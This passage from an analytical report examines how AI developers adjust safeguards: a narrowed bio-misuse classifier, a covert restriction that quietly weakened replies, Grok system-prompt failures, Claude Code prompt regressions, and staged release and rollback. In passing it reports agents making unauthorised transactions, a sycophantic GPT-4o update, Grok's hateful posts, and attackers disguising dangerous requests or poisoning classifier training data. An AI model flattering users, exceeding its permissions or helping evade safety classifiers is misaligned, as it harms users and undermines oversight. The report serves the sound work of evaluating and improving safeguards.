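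That figure measures the drop in blocking, not any rise in missed harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier caught 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. Whether the new one catches 990 or 900 would hardly affect the number of fallbacks, because harmful requests are such a small part of the traffic. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't publish a miss rate for either version or mention any outside test of the change.

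There are good reasons to think the added risk is small. The old boundary was so wide that most of the requests the new one leaves out must be harmless, and retraining can also make a classifier better at telling two kinds of request apart. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and a narrower boundary gives them more subjects to use as cover. Anthropic also believes that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon, so missing even a few more dangerous requests could be serious.

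Anthropic could settle much of this by running both classifiers on the same harmful prompts and publishing the two catch rates. It could also review a random sample of the requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one allows. If reviewers found nothing harmful in 3,000 of them, the harmful share would probably be below 0.1%. Testers would still need to try to get harmful requests past the new classifier, since today's traffic doesn't include the methods people will invent to evade it. SecureBio's test of OpenAI's safeguards is a better model for reporting this kind of change, because it gives both the refusal rate for harmful requests and the share of harmless ones allowed.

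Speeding up classifier updates creates another risk. *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can corrupt the training data when a classifier is updated automatically from reported attacks.

### Restrictions that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction that weakened its replies when the system detected requests for help developing advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours of the launch, and the next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The system now openly sends such requests to Opus 4.8.

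One advantage of a secret safeguard is that an attacker who gets a mediocre answer instead of a visible block may not realise they need to rephrase the request. But honest users don't realise that anything happened either. A researcher whose experiment failed because of deliberately poor advice would probably blame the experiment. Anthropic would also have had trouble finding false positives, because users can't report the ones they don't notice.

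The policy affected a tiny share of traffic, so it probably did little damage to ordinary work. It did more damage to trust, because any user who got a disappointing answer now had a reason to wonder whether it was intentional. Anthropic could reverse the policy in a day because it only had to change what happened after detection. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

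### Prompt edits that went wrong

In 2025, two changes to the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused much more conspicuous failures. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process, and began publishing its prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update that was live for 16 hours and included instructions not to worry about causing offence and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying model wasn't at fault.

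Both failures were easy to notice because Grok was posting in public. An edit Anthropic made in April 2026 was harder to notice because it made the company's coding agent only slightly worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company wanted to make its new Opus 4.7 model less wordy. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. Anthropic shipped the instruction on 16 April, then ran broader tests in which it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

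A drop that small is hard to find. If an agent passes 80% of its tasks and a new prompt lowers that rate by three percentage points, a developer would need about 1,400 tasks per version to distinguish the change reliably from chance. Few teams would run a test that large to check one sentence about length. The sentence probably looked harmless, although Anthropic already knew that Opus 4.7's wordiness helped it with hard problems.

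Anthropic was running the broader tests only because users had been complaining since early March. The complaints began because two other changes had made Claude Code worse before the word limits were introduced.

| Change to Claude Code | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
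| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The main model's weights hadn't changed, so retraining it in response to the complaints would have taken weeks without addressing the cause.

A well-designed prompt can still prevent a lot of harm. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without its confirmation policy for risky actions. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. Its rate of service disruption rose slightly, from 0.8% to 1.0%, which may well be chance. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the agents finished or how often they asked for approval they didn't need, so it's unclear how much the policy inconveniences users.

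### Staged release, regression suites and rollback

Releasing a change in stages works best against common, obvious faults. It would have exposed the faults behind the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages within minutes. Subtler faults take longer to detect. Suppose a retrained model produces disallowed content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%. The developer needs about 115,000 replies from each version to be reasonably sure of the increase. If the service sends a million replies a day and 1% of them come from the new model, collecting enough of its replies takes nearly 12 days.

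Waiting 12 days is fine for a model that writes more pleasantly, but not for one that fixes a vulnerability attackers are exploiting, because the old version would meanwhile still produce 99% of replies. The developer also has to measure the right thing during the trial. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well with its trial users, who liked the flattery.

A regression suite is a fixed set of old cases that each new version has to pass. It's the easiest way to make sure an old failure hasn't come back, and OpenAI used one to check Astra against earlier jailbreaks. It works for classifiers and prompts as well as models. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, which should make another unnoticed 3% drop less likely. It will also slow down prompt edits, so they will lose some of their speed advantage over retraining.

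A suite can only contain failures that somebody thought of, and Anthropic's original tests missed the effect of the word limits. Tests can also be set up incorrectly, which is why OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them. And if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same cases, it may learn those cases without improving at anything else. It helps to add newly reported failures, keep some cases out of training, and list every negative flip, which shows what broke even when the average has improved.

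Rollback can shorten a regression only after someone notices it. Anthropic could have removed the word limits on the day it shipped them if it had known about the regression. Rollback also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. xAI could delete Grok's posts after the July failure, but people had already read them.

Rolling back a change does more harm when the change was a safety fix. Anthropic could withdraw its word limits with longer responses as the only drawback, but withdrawing the June classifier to spare programmers the extra blocks would have let Amazon's jailbreak work again. A developer usually has to keep a flawed safety fix while it builds a better one, and users put up with the false positives in the meantime. Fable 5's biology users waited 59 days from launch for the narrower classifier, including the 19 days when nobody could use the model.
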